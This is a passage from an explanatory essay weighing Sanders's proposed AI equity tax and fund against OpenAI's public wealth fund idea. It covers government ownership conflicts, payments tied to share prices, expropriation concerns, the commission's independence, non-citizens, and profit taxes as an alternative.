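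Defenders can reply that the government already has a stake in these companies because it taxes their profits. The bill also tells the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as financial solvency. The directors the commission chose could put those goals ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit, and commissioners couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. Norway, which owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, leaves offshore safety to a separate agency. Separating the owner from the regulator is a good way to keep officials from being too lenient, but it doesn't stop voters from wanting larger checks.

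A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to favor the company over its competitors. This problem would go away if the other developers all accepted Altman's invitation.

### Payments that follow the stock market

Futurism objected that OpenAI's fund would tie people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Sanders's fund would have the same weakness. Its payout would depend on its average value over a single year, whereas Alaska's dividend formula uses five years of income. Sanders's office points out that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would owe nothing, but people who relied on the payments would get less.

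Some exposure to AI companies could be useful because their shares would probably be worth most if machines did most of the work, which is also when people would most need the money. The greater danger is that AI destroys jobs while competition keeps the companies' profits low. The broad fund in OpenAI's April paper would do better in that case because it would also own shares in the businesses that benefit from using cheap AI. A fund that started with only AI shares would have to sell many of them to become that broad.

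### Expropriation and investment

The bill's strongest opponents think it would ruin the industry. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the bill would deter innovation and hand China the lead in AI. The Center Square reported that one analyst called the idea "nutty" and that others expected companies to move abroad.

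A libertarian such as Nozick would regard taking half of a company that had wronged nobody as expropriation. Investors could also ask a court to strike the tax down. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and requires Congress to divide some taxes on property among the states by population. Sanders's bill labels the tax an excise on AI activity, possibly to avoid the second rule.

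Defenders can answer that a one-time tax can't discourage investments that people have already made. It would also leave the companies' cash untouched. A company couldn't easily avoid the tax by moving abroad, because the bill would generally still treat it as American if its owners stayed the same or its managers stayed in the United States. The bill would do less to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

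But the one-time tax would in effect recur, because companies would have to give the Treasury matching shares whenever they issued new ones. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the Treasury, sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center. It must give the Treasury the same number of shares for nothing. If the data center adds $10 billion to the company's value, the original private owners' part falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The data center would have to add $20 billion for them to break even. This is a serious flaw for an industry that raises so much money from investors. Sanders could fix it by exempting shares sold for cash, but the public's half would then shrink with each sale. A donated 5% stake would have far less effect on investment, even if companies had to keep it at 5% when they issued more shares.

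### How much power should the state have over AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline misstates the timing of the payment, objects that the bill would also create a new system of regulation. Control is part of the bill's purpose, since Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that hurt the public so that a few billionaires no longer decide the future of AI.

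The commission might be less independent than its name suggests. The president would choose all seven members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate approval. For five of the seats, those leaders would have to consult a senior member of the other party, but they could ignore the advice. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court has weakened similar protections against removal at other agencies since 2020. A president whose party controlled Congress might therefore gain a great deal of influence over every major AI company.

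American Action Forum argues that giving the government board seats would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. A single owner of half of every AI company would have less reason to want the companies to undercut one another's prices. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but it would be difficult to prove that directors chosen by the same seven people had held a company back from competing with a rival.

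A smaller stake without votes avoids most of these dangers, but leaves the present owners in charge. It also doesn't stop a president from privately pressuring a company that wants a favor.

### People outside the United States

OpenAI's fund would pay citizens, while Sanders wants to raise the living standards of everyone in the United States. An immigrant without citizenship might therefore benefit from his plan but not from OpenAI's. The woman in Nairobi would get nothing from either. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States, although The Decoder quotes its statement that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

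Leaving her out is harder for Sanders to justify, because he bases the tax on humanity's shared knowledge. The bill could also make her worse off. Issuing new shares to the Treasury would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's stake from about 26% to 13%, or from about $220 billion to $110 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. The Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity, so the tax would move money from a charity that may help Kenyans to a fund that may not. Anthropic's founders would also have about half as much to give away.

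Sanders could reply that Americans would at least have a vote on how to use the money, while nobody can make the Foundation spend anything in Kenya. Congress could also share some of it with other countries. A tenth of the fund's payout, $35 billion a year or about $100 per American, would nearly replace what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025.

### Taxing profits or capital instead

The government could also raise the money through ordinary taxes. OpenAI's April paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income, on wealthy people's capital gains and on lasting profits from AI, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. These taxes wouldn't give the government votes in AI companies or a special interest in any one of them. The Treasury could spend the revenue on a fixed benefit that wouldn't fall with AI share prices.

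Sanders chose shares because he thinks they are far more valuable than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A profits tax collects little from a loss-making company like Anthropic, while a shareholder gains as soon as the company's value rises. A tax paid in shares is also harder to avoid, because moving profits abroad on paper doesn't change what the whole business is worth.

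The advantage is smaller than it looks if the fund has to wait for dividends. A 5% stake without votes then works much like a permanent 5% tax on whatever the company pays its shareholders. Capital gains taxes could bring in cash earlier, when founders and investors sell their shares.

The federal corporate income tax raised about $530 billion in 2024. Congress would still need to collect about two-thirds more from companies to pay everyone the $1,000 that Sanders hopes for, but only about 7% more to match a 5% stake in all of the same companies.
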